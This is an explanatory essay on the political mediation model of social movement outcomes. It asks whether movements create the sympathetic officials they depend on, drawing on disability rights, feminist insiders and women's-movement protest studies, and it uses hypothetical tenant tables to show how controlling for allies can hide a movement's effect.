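# Whether social movements can create the sympathetic officials they need

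## What the political mediation model says about sympathetic officials

The political mediation model is a theory in political sociology about when social movements change government policy. The sociologist Edwin Amenta has developed it with co-authors since the early 1990s, starting with the Townsend movement, which campaigned for old-age pensions in the United States in the 1930s and 1940s. According to the model, a movement cannot make policy itself, so it has to influence people who can, and its success depends on political conditions, including whether officials already sympathize with the movement. Critics reply that movements often elect, recruit or persuade those officials, in which case the movement itself created some of the "conditions".

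### Movements, outcomes and allies

*The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) defines political social movements as actors and organisations that mobilise ordinary citizens for sustained political action, to correct a lack of power and change society through the state. Amenta usually calls such a group a "challenger". *Democratic States and Social Movements* (Amenta and Young, 1999) contrasts challengers with "members of the polity", the groups that everyday politics already serves. On this definition, the National Organization for Women is a movement organisation even though it is long established, while the Chamber of Commerce is not. Lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences count as movement activity alongside marches and civil disobedience, so a group that only briefs legislators and backs candidates can still qualify.

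A policy outcome is a change in what the state does, and researchers have argued over which changes to credit to a movement. Earlier researchers looked at whether an organisation got what it demanded. Amenta and colleagues prefer to look at collective benefits, meaning gains that reach everyone in the group a movement claims to represent, including people who never joined. By this standard, a movement that loses its own bill may still succeed if it pushes the government into a smaller version. Amenta and colleagues also split policymaking into four stages: getting an issue onto the agenda, writing the bill, passing it, and putting it into effect. Protest has the most influence at the first stage.

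At every stage, a president or governor, a legislator, an administrator or a judge makes the decision, rather than the movement itself. A sympathetic official, or ally, is an elected or appointed official who favours the movement's goal. Some allies only vote the way the movement wants. A champion is an ally who spends time and political standing on the goal, for example by sponsoring a bill.

### How the model works

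Amenta and colleagues treat large numbers of committed people and a plausible claim as necessary for a movement's influence, but not sufficient. They compare the idea that these are enough to friends chipping in for a pizza, which arrives once everybody has paid. Policy works differently because the people who contribute to a movement don't decide policy. What helps a movement recruit can even hurt it later. McVeigh and co-authors found that the us-against-them language that built the Ku Klux Klan's membership reduced its influence over elections.

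Officials want to keep or expand an electoral coalition or to gain public support, and administrators want support for their bureau's mission. In the model, a movement gets results when officials believe it can advance or disrupt those aims. To win new benefits, it will typically need help from officials who already share its views.

How much pressure the movement must apply depends on who is in office. Where the governing party is supportive, and the relevant agency is both professional and supportive, limited or symbolic protest will probably be enough. Without a supportive government or an agency with real authority, the movement needs what Amenta calls assertive action, which is a threat or promise that affects something officials value, often their jobs. Examples include backing an opponent, running a candidate, or bypassing the legislature with a ballot initiative. Assertive in this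 sense does not mean louder or more unruly. Amenta and colleagues argue that politicians are much less afraid of a movement occupying their offices than of it removing them from office. *The Strategies and Contexts of Social Protest* (1999) tested this pairing of action and political context on pension politics in California, and found that the movement's impact varied with the context roughly as the model predicts.

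Amenta and Elliott (2019), in *What Drives Progressive Policy?*, write the model as a logical recipe. In plain words it runs:

mobilisation AND (assertive action OR a friendly party in power OR a strong agency) AND no democratic obstacles → new policy

Mobilisation stands outside the brackets because it is always needed, together with at least one of the three items inside. "Democratic obstacles" covers two situations in which the authors expect movements to have little influence. One is a polity that keeps many people from voting, as the American South did before the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The other is a patronage-based party system, where leaders prefer favours they can hand to individual supporters over programmes that pay everyone who qualifies.

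In this version, a movement can win without a friendly party in power, so one that faces unfriendly officials can try something else. The political scientist Marco Giugni has proposed a stricter version, in which mobilisation, an allied government and favourable public opinion must all be present at the same time. A movement without allies in government would then have to wait for them or create them.

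The requirements also depend on how ambitious the movement's goals are. For far-reaching national change in the United States, Amenta and colleagues think a movement will probably need all of these at once: a favourable partisan context, an issue already on the agenda, strong organisation, credible claims aimed at both elites and the public, and plausible assertive action, such as a campaign to punish opponents and help friends at the polls. Friendly officials and electoral strength can no longer substitute for each other, because the movement needs both.

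### One bill in four situations

A hypothetical tenants' movement illustrates the basic version of the model. It has 40,000 members in one state and wants a law requiring landlords to test tap water for lead. Tenants vote freely, the parties do not rely on patronage, and no state agency has much authority over the matter. The only things that vary are who holds office and what the movement does.

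| | Mild action: a march, a petition, testimony at a hearing | Assertive action: backing challengers to incumbents, threatening a ballot initiative |
|---|---|---|
| **Governor and majority favour testing** | The bill probably passes. The march shows leaders that voters care about something they already wanted to do. | The bill probably passes, but it would probably have passed with less effort. |
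| **Governor and majority are indifferent or opposed** | The bill probably dies in committee after a polite hearing. | The bill has a chance. Members with narrow majorities may vote for it to keep their seats. |

The same march gets a law in the top row and nothing in the bottom row, so an analyst can learn little from the number of marches or members alone. The bottom right-hand cell makes the model more than a claim that movements win when the government agrees with them. In that cell, nobody in office has come to care about lead, but some officials have realized they could lose an election if they oppose the tenants.

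There is evidence that assertive action can work without a friendly government. Amenta and Elliott sorted 48 American states by their combinations of conditions to see which combinations went with generous old-age pensions in 1936–38. One combination was strong mobilisation and assertive action in states not controlled by Democrats, the friendly party, among them California and Oregon. About half of the states that their analysis explains reached generous pensions by movement routes of this kind. The other half did so through strong agencies, in some cases alongside a Democratic government, and mobilisation is not part of those combinations. So neither a strong movement nor a friendly government was necessary in every state. The study covers only one policy in one period, though, and the elderly were an unusually sympathetic group, as Amenta and Elliott acknowledge.

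Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles published in leading sociology journals between 2001 and 2009, covering 54 movements or organisations. Researchers found at least one positive effect on a political outcome in 50 of the 54 cases, and in 47 of those 50 (94 per cent) the size of the effect varied with some other factor. The reviewers count this in the political mediation model's favour. The other factor was the partisan context for 18 movements, while in other cases it was the mix of tactics or the stage a bill had reached. The 94 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that movements rarely affect policy on their own, but much weaker evidence that sympathetic officials make the difference. Most of the cases also come from a handful of the largest American movements.

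### Where the critique bites

In the table, the tenants choose their column but not their row. Yet tenants who campaign against incumbents may change the row as well as frighten those officials. If their candidates win enough seats, next year's bill starts in the top row, and a march may then be enough to pass it.

The model treats officials' dispositions as an input that helps explain policy, but movements spend much of their effort changing those dispositions. An analyst who looks only at the second year will see a friendly legislature and a mild protest. They will miss the work that made the legislature friendly a year earlier and conclude that the tenants were lucky.

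Amenta and his colleagues describe a recursive relation between movements and states, in which states shape how movements organise and movements try to reshape states. They use "inclusion", a term adapted from the sociologist William Gamson, for challengers gaining positions in the state by election or appointment, and they accept that it can lead to collective benefits. In the United States, they write, appointment to an agency or commission is much more common than election. They also describe the lasting ties that labour and civil rights groups formed with the Democratic Party and that the Christian Right formed with the Republicans. They rank a change in the rules of politics, such as winning the vote for an excluded group, as the greatest impact a movement can have, because it increases what the group gains from everything it does afterwards.

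Amenta and Young give a reason to expect a lot of this activity in America. Where the candidate with the most votes wins the seat, small new parties rarely survive, so challengers focus on existing parties and their politicians. Under proportional representation, they might have founded a party instead.

The model's measure of assertive action also includes elected allies. Amenta and Elliott count running candidates successfully as one form of assertive action. For the early pension years, they measured assertive action by the share of a state's congressional delegation elected in 1936 with the pension movement's endorsement. A state with half its delegation endorsed scored as fully assertive. Those members of Congress did not set their states' pension levels, so the share is best read as a sign of the movement's electoral weight. Still, the "assertive action" in the California and Oregon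 result consists, in the data, of sympathetic officials who had won office.

The model takes elections into account, but its recipe lists assertive action and a friendly party in power as alternatives and does not represent the possibility that one produces the other. Researchers have seldom looked for that link either. Only one of the 54 cases in the 2010 review had an election result as its outcome. That was the study of the Klan, which found that the movement's effect was negative. Amenta and colleagues acknowledge that scholars have often claimed that movements' electoral work has influence but have rarely demonstrated it.

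A study of one legislative session can treat the legislature's membership as given with little harm, because the membership hardly changes in that time. The assumption is much riskier in a study that covers ten years and five elections.

### Three routes to an ally

A movement can gain an ally in three ways, and they call for different evidence.

Replacement means changing who holds the office. Amenta and colleagues report research by Kenneth Andrews which found that African American candidates' electoral success across Mississippi counties depended significantly on the strength of the local civil rights movement.

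Conversion changes the position of someone already in office. Amenta and Elliott cite officials who adopted the positions of Tea Party organisations, conservative groups of the Obama years, because they feared a challenger in their next primary. So converted officials need not have changed their beliefs, and those who switched out of fear may well switch back when the fear passes.

Activation turns an official who already agreed with a movement but did little into a champion. In the invented state, an example would be a legislator who had always voted for clean-water rules and agrees to sponsor the lead bill after tenants in her district keep asking her to.

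Activation fits the model best. The legislator was sympathetic before the tenants arrived, as the model assumes, and they changed how much she did about it. Replacement and conversion fit less well because in those cases the movement changes the disposition itself.

### Tautology and endogeneity

Two objections to explanations of this kind apply to the broader idea of political opportunity, which covers any feature of the political environment, such as divided elites or available allies, that supposedly helps a movement arise or succeed. Part of the problem is that the idea is so broad. Goldstone (2004) asks whether opportunity includes only structural facts or also people's perceptions, and Amenta and Young note complaints that scholars have sometimes stated their claims about it imprecisely.

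The tautology charge is that analysts identify opportunities only by the success those opportunities are meant to explain. If an analyst calls the legislature "favourable" because it passed the tenants' bill, and then says the bill passed because the legislature was favourable, no result could have proved the explanation wrong.

Endogeneity is the problem that a supposed cause, here the presence of allies, is a product of the movement or of something that also produced the movement. If a poisoning scandal both drew more tenants into the movement and got their allies elected, a researcher who finds sympathetic officials wherever lead laws pass cannot tell how much the officials, the tenants and the scandal each contributed.

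## The case that allies mostly come before movements

Tenants who vote out hostile legislators may be a rare exception. On one view, sympathetic officials usually take office for reasons that have little to do with any movement, and the movement forms afterwards. The argument has four parts. Large forces such as the economy determine who holds office. Movements tend to form once allies have appeared. Officials sometimes help to build the movement. And when researchers compare the number of protests with what legislatures do, the protests often seem to make little difference. These claims come from different authors, few of whom would accept all four. One of them, the political scientist Lee Ann Banaszak, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from her own evidence.

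### Elections turn on bigger things than movements

Voters punish governing parties for recessions, and the American president's party has lost House seats in nearly every midterm election since the Second World War. Electoral rules can then turn a small swing in votes into a large one in seats. Most movements are tiny compared with these shifts in votes. If two million people vote in the tenants' state, a rise of three percentage points in one party's share is 60,000 votes. The tenants have 40,000 members, and many of them would have voted for the friendlier party anyway.

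Disability policy is a real example. In *From the Government to the Streets*, the sociologist David Pettinicchio (2012) traced what Congress did about disability between 1961 and 2006. He credits much of the growth in attention to the Democratic majorities of the 1960s. The disability movement had barely begun to protest by then, so it cannot have elected them. He also estimates that Congress held six or seven fewer disability hearings a year when Republicans controlled the House. But in the period he studied, Republicans controlled the House only from 1995 onwards, so the estimate may reflect other changes in the same decade.

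Some movements may be able to change election results even if most can't. If the majority in the tenants' legislature rests on two seats, each won by 300 votes, a few hundred tenants in the right places could overturn it. A movement also doesn't always need a majority, since one champion on the right committee may be enough to get a bill started. It can also try to influence nominations, where far fewer people vote and where, according to some theories of parties, organised groups choose the candidates. The civil rights movement in Mississippi helped to change who held office. So the size argument is a fair presumption about the average movement, but not about one with a lot of money or with members concentrated in close districts.

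### Movements that formed after an opening

The main support for the second part of the argument comes from research on political opportunity. *Protest and Political Opportunities* (Meyer 2004) reviews three decades of it. In the sociologist Doug McAdam's account of the civil rights movement, activism took off only once outside conditions allowed it. The Southern cotton economy collapsed, Black Americans moved to Northern cities where their votes counted, and lynchings declined, all of which made organising safer or more valuable. The Supreme Court's 1954 decision against school segregation, *Brown v. Board of Education*, then made change seem possible, and sympathetic statements by Presidents Kennedy and Johnson made activism more legitimate. In Anne Costain's account, the women's movement similarly grew after Congress began to pay attention to discrimination against women. The Townsend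 movement's clubs also gained more members in states with allies and a favourable party system.

The order of events depends on where the story starts, though. *Brown* resulted from lawsuits by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and lawsuits are movement activity. Kennedy and Johnson spoke as presidents years after the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955–56. Earlier activists had helped create the opening that seemed available to activists in 1963.

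In other cases, activism peaks when officials are unsympathetic. Meyer's own research on the American campaign against nuclear weapons found that activists reached the widest audiences when government policy was most hawkish and the usual routes to influence had closed. Activism was least visible when the White House welcomed arms-control advocates and the State Department employed them. Meyer reports a similar pattern for environmentalists and for both sides of the abortion debate. He concludes that political opportunity theory, at least in the forms researchers have tested, generally does badly in direct tests against rival explanations. Critics such as Goodwin and Jasper go further and argue that the theory neglects activists' own choices.

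Meyer reconciles these cases persuasively. Groups normally shut out of politics, such as ethnic or sexual minorities, may need some sign of openness before they organise. Middle-class peace and environmental campaigners already have access, and they protest when they lose it. If he is right, allies tend to come first for the least powerful groups, while losing allies does more to start movements among better-connected ones.

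### Disability rights, where officials moved first

Disability rights "began as an elite-driven movement", as Pettinicchio puts it in *Politics of Empowerment*. From the 1920s a small circle of legislators, federal agencies, professional bodies and charities ran American disability policy. This circle wanted to rehabilitate disabled people for ordinary life and work, and treated them as clients of social services. In the late 1960s some members of Congress began to treat access and discrimination as questions of civil rights instead. Congress passed the Architectural Barriers Act, on access to federal buildings, in 1968 and the Rehabilitation Act, whose Section 504 banned discrimination against disabled people in programmes that receive federal money, in 1973.

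According to Pettinicchio, nobody was pressing the government for civil rights for disabled people at first, not even the established disability charities, which had benefited from the old system. Legislators had their own reasons to act. Senator Bob Dole was disabled, and Hubert Humphrey had seen people close to him suffer injustice. Ambitious newcomers liked an issue that appealed to both parties and that hardly anyone opposed in principle. President Nixon vetoed the Rehabilitation Act twice, but he objected to its cost, not to Section 504.

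To establish who acted first, Pettinicchio collected data on 1,275 congressional hearings, more than 300 laws and more than 800 organisations. He also searched four newspapers for disability protests and found 179 over the 45 years. Only six came before the fight over the Rehabilitation Act, all between 1966 and 1969, and their common theme was cuts to wages, special education and welfare. Protests averaged fewer than one a year up to 1971 and about five a year for the rest of the decade, when activists could demand that the government honour rights it had already granted.

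He then tested the direction of influence with a statistical model in which protest and government action could each affect the other. Seven extra House hearings predicted about two extra protests the following year. New laws also predicted protest, but less reliably. Protest did not predict House hearings or laws. In a simpler analysis, protest seemed to increase Senate hearings, but the effect disappeared once he allowed for influence in both directions.

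This is good evidence that street protest did not put disability rights on the agenda, but the analysis uses one observation per year, so it can't show which came first when a hearing and a protest happened in the same year. Newspapers also miss small protests and most lobbying. The pattern of officials acting first and protest following did not repeat with the next landmark law. Pettinicchio finds little sign that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 set off further protest.

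Activists were also protesting before the 1973 Act became law. Pettinicchio recounts in *Sixty Years of Visible Protest in the Disability Struggle for Equality* that about thirty of them blocked traffic in Manhattan on 3 November 1972 to confront Nixon's re-election campaign over his veto. In April 1977, after the government had delayed the rules needed to enforce Section 504, protesters occupied regional offices of the responsible department for seventeen days, and the government signed the rules. Officials had written the right into law under little pressure, but the executive branch had to be pushed to carry it out.

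A larger complication is that some of the officials got the idea from working on civil rights laws for Black Americans, where they saw a clear parallel. The civil rights movement therefore helped create the disability movement's first allies, even though the disability movement itself did not. An analyst who looks at one movement at a time will attribute those allies to good luck.

### Feminists inside the federal government

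The early women's movement raises a different problem, because some of its activists were themselves government officials. In December 1967 the *Washington Post* printed a photograph of Mary Eastwood picketing the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination. The National Organization for Women (NOW) had called the protest because the agency allowed separate "male" and "female" job advertisements. The caption did not mention that Eastwood worked for the government. So did many, perhaps most, of the other picketers, as Banaszak found in *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State* (2010). They and the organisers worked in places such as the Justice Department, the Navy Department and the Central Intelligence Agency. Some government employees helped organise events but stayed away on the day because they feared their supervisors.

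Banaszak worked through archives and interviewed forty feminists who had held senior federal jobs. *The unobtrusive action of femocrats* (Bereni, 2011), a review of her book, sets out the sequence she established. From the Second World War onward, a handful of women reached senior posts and got to know one another, largely through women's professional associations. Several then served on or worked with the Presidential Commission on the Status of Women, which Kennedy created in 1961. These women pressed for enforcement of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which outlawed sex discrimination at work. They were already in government when NOW was founded in 1966, and their contacts, information and resources played a crucial part in its early growth.

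The sociologist Jo Freeman, who watched the movement emerge, puts the events in a different order. In her review of *The Women's Movement Inside and Outside the State*, she argues that so much law benefiting women passed in the early 1970s largely because feminist insiders came forward after the movement became public in 1970. Outsiders created a visible demand, and insiders then used their positions to write the laws and regulations. The two accounts are compatible if one explains how insiders helped to found an organisation in 1966 and the other explains how public pressure gave them far more room to act a few years later. Freeman adds that some of Banaszak's interviewees were in government before the movement erupted and others joined it later.

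We can't tell from the interviews how common this was. Banaszak found her subjects by snowball sampling, in which each person suggests others. This is a sensible way to find people who kept their activism quiet, but it tends to turn up people who knew each other, and it doesn't measure how many officials stayed out of the movement. Freeman also points out that not all movements start with so many well-placed insiders. Banaszak notes that the civil rights movement had fewer, because discrimination had kept Black Americans out of government jobs.

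Supporters of the allies-first view might claim Eastwood, an official who favoured the movement's goal, as an ally who came before it. Banaszak thinks this is wrong. Allies have their own reasons for helping and stop when it no longer suits them. Kennedy's commission, for example, owed something to his need for women's votes and to his party's wish to avoid the Equal Rights Amendment, which labour unions opposed. Eastwood and her colleagues, however, were committed to the cause and passed on information freely, even under hostile administrations. If researchers count such people as "political conditions", Banaszak argues, they credit those conditions with work that the movement did. The associations where these women met also dated from an earlier wave of feminism, so even these officials had ties to an earlier movement.

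That objection seems right for Eastwood, but it does not apply to every friendly official. Dole, for example, sat in the Senate but was not a member of a disability movement. The useful test is whether the person took part in the movement's own organisations and accepted risks for them. By that test, only a minority of officials are activists.

### Counting protests and votes

If protest seldom influences a legislature, a movement is also less likely to create its own allies there. In *Protest Events* (1999), Soule, McAdam and colleagues tested the effect of women's collective action on Congress from 1956 to 1979, dividing the period into 96 quarters. Using the *New York Times* index, they counted 318 "insider" events (action within institutional politics) and 101 "outsider" events, such as demonstrations. Their outcomes were the number of congressional hearings on women's issues and the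 number of recorded votes on those issues in the House and in the Senate.

Neither insider nor outsider events increased hearings or Senate votes. Insider events increased the number of House votes, while outsider events, if anything, reduced it. The best predictor of all three outcomes was the ratio of women to men in the labour force, which also predicted collective action itself. Soule and colleagues suggest, though not as a final verdict, that women's entry into paid work may have produced both the movement and the attention from Congress. On that reading, the movement and its apparent influence have a common cause, which is a form of endogeneity.

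They also asked what produced the collective action. It rose with the share of women in Congress, as the allies-first view implies, but fell when the president was a Democrat and so, in principle, friendlier. Their analysis takes the number of women in Congress as given, so it cannot show whether the movement had helped to elect them.

Soule and colleagues cite work by Burstein and Freudenburg that also found no direct effect of anti-war demonstrations on Senate votes about Vietnam. Pettinicchio's result for disability laws is similar. These findings can be consistent with the review in which 50 of 54 movements had a positive effect, because a movement needed only one positive effect to count. The women's movement also meets that standard because of the House votes.

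Soule and colleagues also counted votes in Congress without recording how anyone voted, so a vote to restrict abortion counts the same as a vote to protect it. A movement that persuaded forty members to switch sides, without changing how often they voted, would appear to have had no effect. Quarterly counts are better at detecting quick reactions than the slower effects of recruiting candidates. The study gives good reason to doubt that protest by itself gets Congress to act on an issue, but it offers much less evidence about whether the women's movement changed who sat in Congress or what members believed.

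### Allies where the movement is weak

On the allies-first view, officials' sympathy comes from the economy, swings in party support and their own life experiences, so allies should be about as common where the movement is weak as where it is strong. If movements create their allies, there should be more of them where the movement is strong.

To test this in the tenants' state, a researcher could compare 80 legislative districts with similar rents and party loyalties, half with a strong tenants' group and half with a weak one. If 10 of the 40 legislators in each half favoured lead testing after the next election, the tenants would seem to have had no effect on who sympathises with them. If 20 favoured it in the districts with strong groups and 10 in the others, the tenants probably had an effect. The researcher must measure the groups' strength before the officials take up the cause. Allies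 can attract activists, so a researcher who measured later might find strong groups around friendly legislators whom the tenants did nothing to elect or persuade. The researcher must also count activists on the government payroll, or a movement like the feminists of 1966 will look weaker than it was. Even if both halves had equal numbers of allies, activation would still be possible, because the stronger groups might turn more of their allies into champions.

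None of the research on disability or the women's movement has this design, but some of it comes close. Disability rights fits the prediction fairly well. Allies appeared in the 1960s, when there was hardly a movement, and House hearings did not increase when protest grew. Andrews's research on Mississippi counties contradicts the prediction, since Black candidates did better where the local civil rights movement had been stronger. The difference may lie in how politically risky it was to be sympathetic. Support for disability rights offended few voters, so a legislator could adopt the cause for personal reasons or to build a reputation. In a Mississippi county where white officials had kept Black residents from voting, neither a recession nor a national swing to the Democrats was likely to put a Black candidate into office.

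## The charges of circularity and reverse causation

Andrews could count the Black candidates who won office in Mississippi because election results are public. Sympathy is harder to measure, and researchers have often decided which officials were allies after learning the outcome, which critics call circular. Critics also make a separate objection, that even when researchers identify allies properly, they may not know whether the movement created them. A better definition of an ally can fix the circularity, but finding out whether a movement created its allies takes a better research design.

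### A concept that is either empty or false

Goodwin and Jasper (1999) made the best-known charge of circularity in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*. They criticised political process theory, then dominant in the field, which explains movements largely by their political surroundings. Its simplest claim is that movements emerge when political opportunities expand. They argued that, depending on what "opportunity" means, the theory is "tautological, trivial, inadequate, or just plain wrong".

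The claim that movements need opportunities is circular if an opportunity is anything that gives people the chance to act together. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow, one of the theory's leading authors, defines a movement as people with common purposes who challenge opponents or authorities together. On these definitions, no movement could exist without an opportunity, so the claim is true whatever happens in politics and we learn nothing about politics from it.

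Analysts can avoid circularity by listing particular opportunities, but a list that covers everything helpful to a movement is hardly more informative. William Gamson and David Meyer, who work in this tradition themselves, warned that the concept was becoming a sponge that soaked up too much. Goodwin and Jasper point out that Gamson and Meyer's own list nevertheless included institutions, culture, crises, alliances and policy shifts. In the oddest example, a study of the American campaign against intervention in Central America in the 1980s counted President Reagan's preoccupation with the region as an opportunity, although the campaigners were protesting against his policy there.

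A short list of opportunities, by contrast, leaves some movements unexplained. McAdam proposed four items: how open the political system is, how stable the alignments among elites are, whether the movement has elite allies, and how able and inclined the state is to repress it. Other contributors to the same book needed more than these to explain their own cases. One added the state's legitimacy and the international situation to explain the Eastern European revolts of 1989. Some movements also arise when opportunities are shrinking. McAdam himself found it hard to explain the gay rights movement by expanding opportunities. It took off after the Stonewall riot in New York in June 1969, when Richard Nixon had just become president, ending a long period in which Democrats had mostly held the White House.

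Goodwin and Jasper also complain that analysts treat people's choices as if they were fixed structures. A government's stock of police and soldiers changes slowly, for example, but somebody decides whether to send them against a crowd. The same complaint applies to allies, since a senator who takes up a cause has made a choice, and activists may have influenced it. Yet Goodwin and Jasper list "shifts in elite alliances" among the parts of the political environment that movements usually affect marginally or not at all, and laws and court decisions among those that movements affect more. They describe these boundaries as loose, and they say elsewhere in the article that activists sometimes create their own opportunities. Still, even these two critics of structural explanations doubt that movements often realign elites, though winning over one legislator is a smaller task.

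### The replies

In *Paradigm Warriors*, one of the replies published in the same issue, Tarrow (1999) accused Goodwin and Jasper of attacking a caricature. To show how caricature distorts, he wrote two deliberately one-sided accounts of the 1994 uprising in Chiapas, in southern Mexico. In one, rebels simply take advantage of a divided ruling party. In the other, they act because their indigenous identity is threatened, which does not explain the timing because the threat was centuries old. He argued that serious researchers consider opportunities together with social networks, familiar forms of protest and shared beliefs, and study how activists and authorities react to one another.

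Goodwin and Jasper quoted Tarrow's statement that people join movements in response to opportunities and then create new opportunities by acting together. Tarrow objected that a fuller list of causes appeared eight pages earlier in the same book.

Tarrow is right that few researchers think opportunity explains everything. But adding three more factors doesn't make opportunity any easier to test. He nearly concedes this when he criticises his own first sketch of Chiapas for defining opportunity so broadly that an analyst could call any political change an opportunity in hindsight. The sentence that Goodwin and Jasper quoted raises another difficulty. If movements both respond to opportunities and create them, an analyst needs dates to tell which happened.

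The sociologist Charles Tilly, whose work had inspired much of the theory, agreed that explanations in the field were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. But in *Wise Quacks*, Tilly (1999) denied that the leading researchers were unaware of this, and thought that the critics' remedies would make explanation harder. McAdam, a main target of the critique, conceded more. He expressed "considerable sympathy" with the complaint about structural bias (McAdam 2001), but that does not mean he accepted that the theory is circular.

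### When the same condition helps and hurts

Results are inconsistent across studies, as would be expected if analysts could choose their definitions freely. Koopmans (2005), in *The Missing Link Between Structure and Agency*, observes that repression and left-wing government each encourage mobilisation in some studies and discourage it in others. Other studies find that opportunities have no measurable effect.

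Meyer and Minkoff (2004), in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*, deliberately produced this kind of inconsistency using one dataset on one movement. For each year from 1955 to 1985, they recorded the number of American civil rights protests, the number of new Black protest and advocacy organisations, and federal spending on the Commission on Civil Rights. They then tried to predict each outcome with two models. The "structural" model used changes in rules and power, such as Black voter registration and the period after the civil rights laws of the mid-1960s, measured in the same year as the outcome. The "signal" model used things activists would notice, such as the number of Black members of Congress and newspaper coverage, mostly measured a year earlier. Some conditions, including the president's party, appeared in both models.

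In the structural model, protest was about 76 per cent higher under Democratic presidents and lower when the commission's budget was larger. In the signal model, the president's party had no clear effect, but protest rose with the Democratic lead in the House and fell by about 15 per cent for each additional Black member of Congress. Which allies appear to matter therefore depends on the model used.

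The result also depended on which outcome was measured. When the president spoke favourably about civil rights in the annual State of the Union address, activists founded fewer organisations. They seem to have protested more, but that result appeared only in a model that left out general political conditions.

Some of these contradictions may be real features of politics. An ally in Congress can encourage protest by making success look likely, or make protest seem unnecessary by giving activists another way to be heard. Meyer and Minkoff favour the second explanation for the Black members of Congress. Their statistics can't show whether it is right, because each full model estimated the effects of at least eight conditions from only 31 years of data. The study shows more convincingly that definitions matter than what caused civil rights protest.

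Koopmans thinks more precise measures would remove some of the confusion. He complains that researchers still use the number of Democrats in Congress to measure opportunity for almost any American movement. But he thinks the larger gap is that nobody has explained how opportunities produce action. He proposes an explanation borrowed from evolutionary biology, in which activists try many tactics and demands, most of which fail, and those that suit the political environment survive and spread. Movements may then come to fit their opportunities even if no activist saw those opportunities clearly.

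That mechanism is plausible, and it doesn't require activists to be good forecasters. It is less useful for answering the charge of circularity. Koopmans accepts that evolutionary theory explains the past much better than it predicts the future, and the critics were objecting to explanation after the event.

### Fifty movements

Goodwin and Jasper later tested the theory more broadly in *Contention in Context*, which brought together researchers who knew particular movements well. For each case, an analyst judged whether any of four opportunities had been clearly important in the movement's rise. An appendix to the book, *Fifty Cases of Political Contention*, records these judgements.

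| Opportunity | Cases in which it was important, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Elite allies | 24 |
| Divisions or conflicts among elites | 24 |
| Increasing access to the political system | 8 |
| Declining repression | 7 |

None of the four was important in 19 of the 50 cases, including the campaign against the Vietnam War, the American animal rights movement and the Iranian Revolution. Allies were also important less often in democracies: in 7 of the 22 cases that the appendix classes as fully democratic, compared with 17 of the other 28. Part of that gap may come from the mix of cases, because the democratic ones include Alcoholics Anonymous and hip-hop, which had little reason to want allies in government.

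This is strong evidence against the idea that a movement needs one of these opportunities before it can emerge. It is much weaker evidence on whether allies make a movement more likely, because all fifty movements emerged and the appendix includes no groups that failed to get going, with or without allies. Koopmans notes that researchers find it hard to look away from the movements that "made it".

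The scores also depend on an analyst's judgement about causes, not just on recorded facts. McAdam, and then Goodwin and Jasper, had cited gay liberation as a movement that arose without expanding opportunities, but the analyst who coded it for the book found all four opportunities important. Amenta found none important for the Townsend pension movement, though a note beside the entry describes the executive as "viewed as sympathetic". The Townsend clubs did gain more members in states with allies, so a condition can help a movement grow even if it wasn't needed to start it.

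### Two definitions of an ally

Suppose a researcher defines an ally as a legislator who voted for the tenants' lead-testing bill. She is bound to find that allies voted for it, because she used that vote to identify them.

Another researcher defines an ally as a legislator who had sponsored, voted for or publicly endorsed a rule on tenants' health or water safety before the tenants launched their campaign for the bill. He lists the 80 legislators who qualify and doesn't change the list afterwards. If 56 of the 80 then vote yes (70 per cent), compared with 12 of the other 120 (10 per cent), earlier sympathy predicted the vote well. If about a third of each group votes yes, it did not predict the vote. His definition is testable because either result was possible when he made the list.

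A list of allies drawn up in advance can still be a bad measure. Party membership, for example, is easy to record beforehand but is a poor way to count allies. Meyer and Minkoff acknowledge that the Democratic majorities in their data included many Southern members who were hostile to civil rights, but they defend the measure as a sign of how much Congress could do when pushed.

The circularity charge hardly applies to the political mediation model as Amenta and Elliott tested it. They found generous pensions in some states that Democrats did not control, which would have been impossible if they had used the pensions to decide which governments were friendly. Much of Goodwin and Jasper's argument is in any case about why movements form rather than what they win, which is the mediation model's subject.

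A looser version of the model is more open to the charge of circularity. In the review of 54 movements, the condition that mattered differed from one movement to another. An analyst who claims only that influence depends on conditions, and names the condition after seeing the result, can explain any outcome. The defence works only if researchers commit to particular conditions beforehand.

The careful researcher knows who the allies were before the bill campaign, but even his list doesn't explain why there were 80 of them. The tenants may have spent the two years before the bill helping to elect these legislators.

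### How controlling for allies can hide a movement

Suppose the tenants organised strongly in 100 of the 200 districts before the last election and weakly in the other 100, and that the two sets of districts were otherwise alike. A strong movement raises a district's chance of having an ally from 20 to 60 per cent. Allies vote for the bill 70 per cent of the time and other legislators 10 per cent of the time.

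| | Allies | Their yes votes | Other legislators | Their yes votes | All yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 districts with a strong movement** | 60 | 42 | 40 | 4 | 46 |
| **100 districts with a weak movement** | 20 | 14 | 80 | 8 | 22 |

Support is 46 per cent where the movement is strong and 22 per cent where it is weak. The 24-point difference comes entirely from the 40 extra allies, each of whom is 60 percentage points more likely to vote yes than the legislator who would otherwise hold the seat.

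An analyst now controls for allies by comparing allies only with allies and other legislators only with other legislators. In both sets of districts, allies vote yes 70 per cent of the time and other legislators 10 per cent. The movement's apparent effect falls from 24 points to zero, and the analyst reports that sympathetic officials passed the bill and the tenants were irrelevant.

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only whether the tenants changed any votes apart from the ones they gained by creating allies. Controlling for a mediator, which is something that lies between a cause and its effect, removes whatever part of the effect passes through it.

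Amenta's model uses "mediation" to mean that political conditions change how much a movement can achieve, which statisticians would call moderation. His critics say that allies are often mediators in the statistical sense as well.

### The same numbers with no effect at all

Meyer and Minkoff warn against leaving protest out of the explanation of policy, as the analyst above has in effect done with the tenants. They also warn against the opposite error of crediting a movement with every policy change and ignoring the broader social changes that produced both.

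To see the second error, suppose that residents of 100 districts were already worried about lead, perhaps because old pipes had been in the local news. Worry makes people organise, so 75 of these districts have a strong tenants' group, compared with 25 of the unworried ones. Worry also makes people vote for sympathetic legislators, so 80 of the worried districts have an ally and none of the unworried ones does. Suppose also that the tenants' groups have no effect on people's opinions or on elections.

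| | Worried districts | Allies there | Unworried districts | Allies there | All allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong movement** | 75 | 60 | 25 | 0 | 60 |
| **Weak movement** | 25 | 20 | 75 | 0 | 20 |

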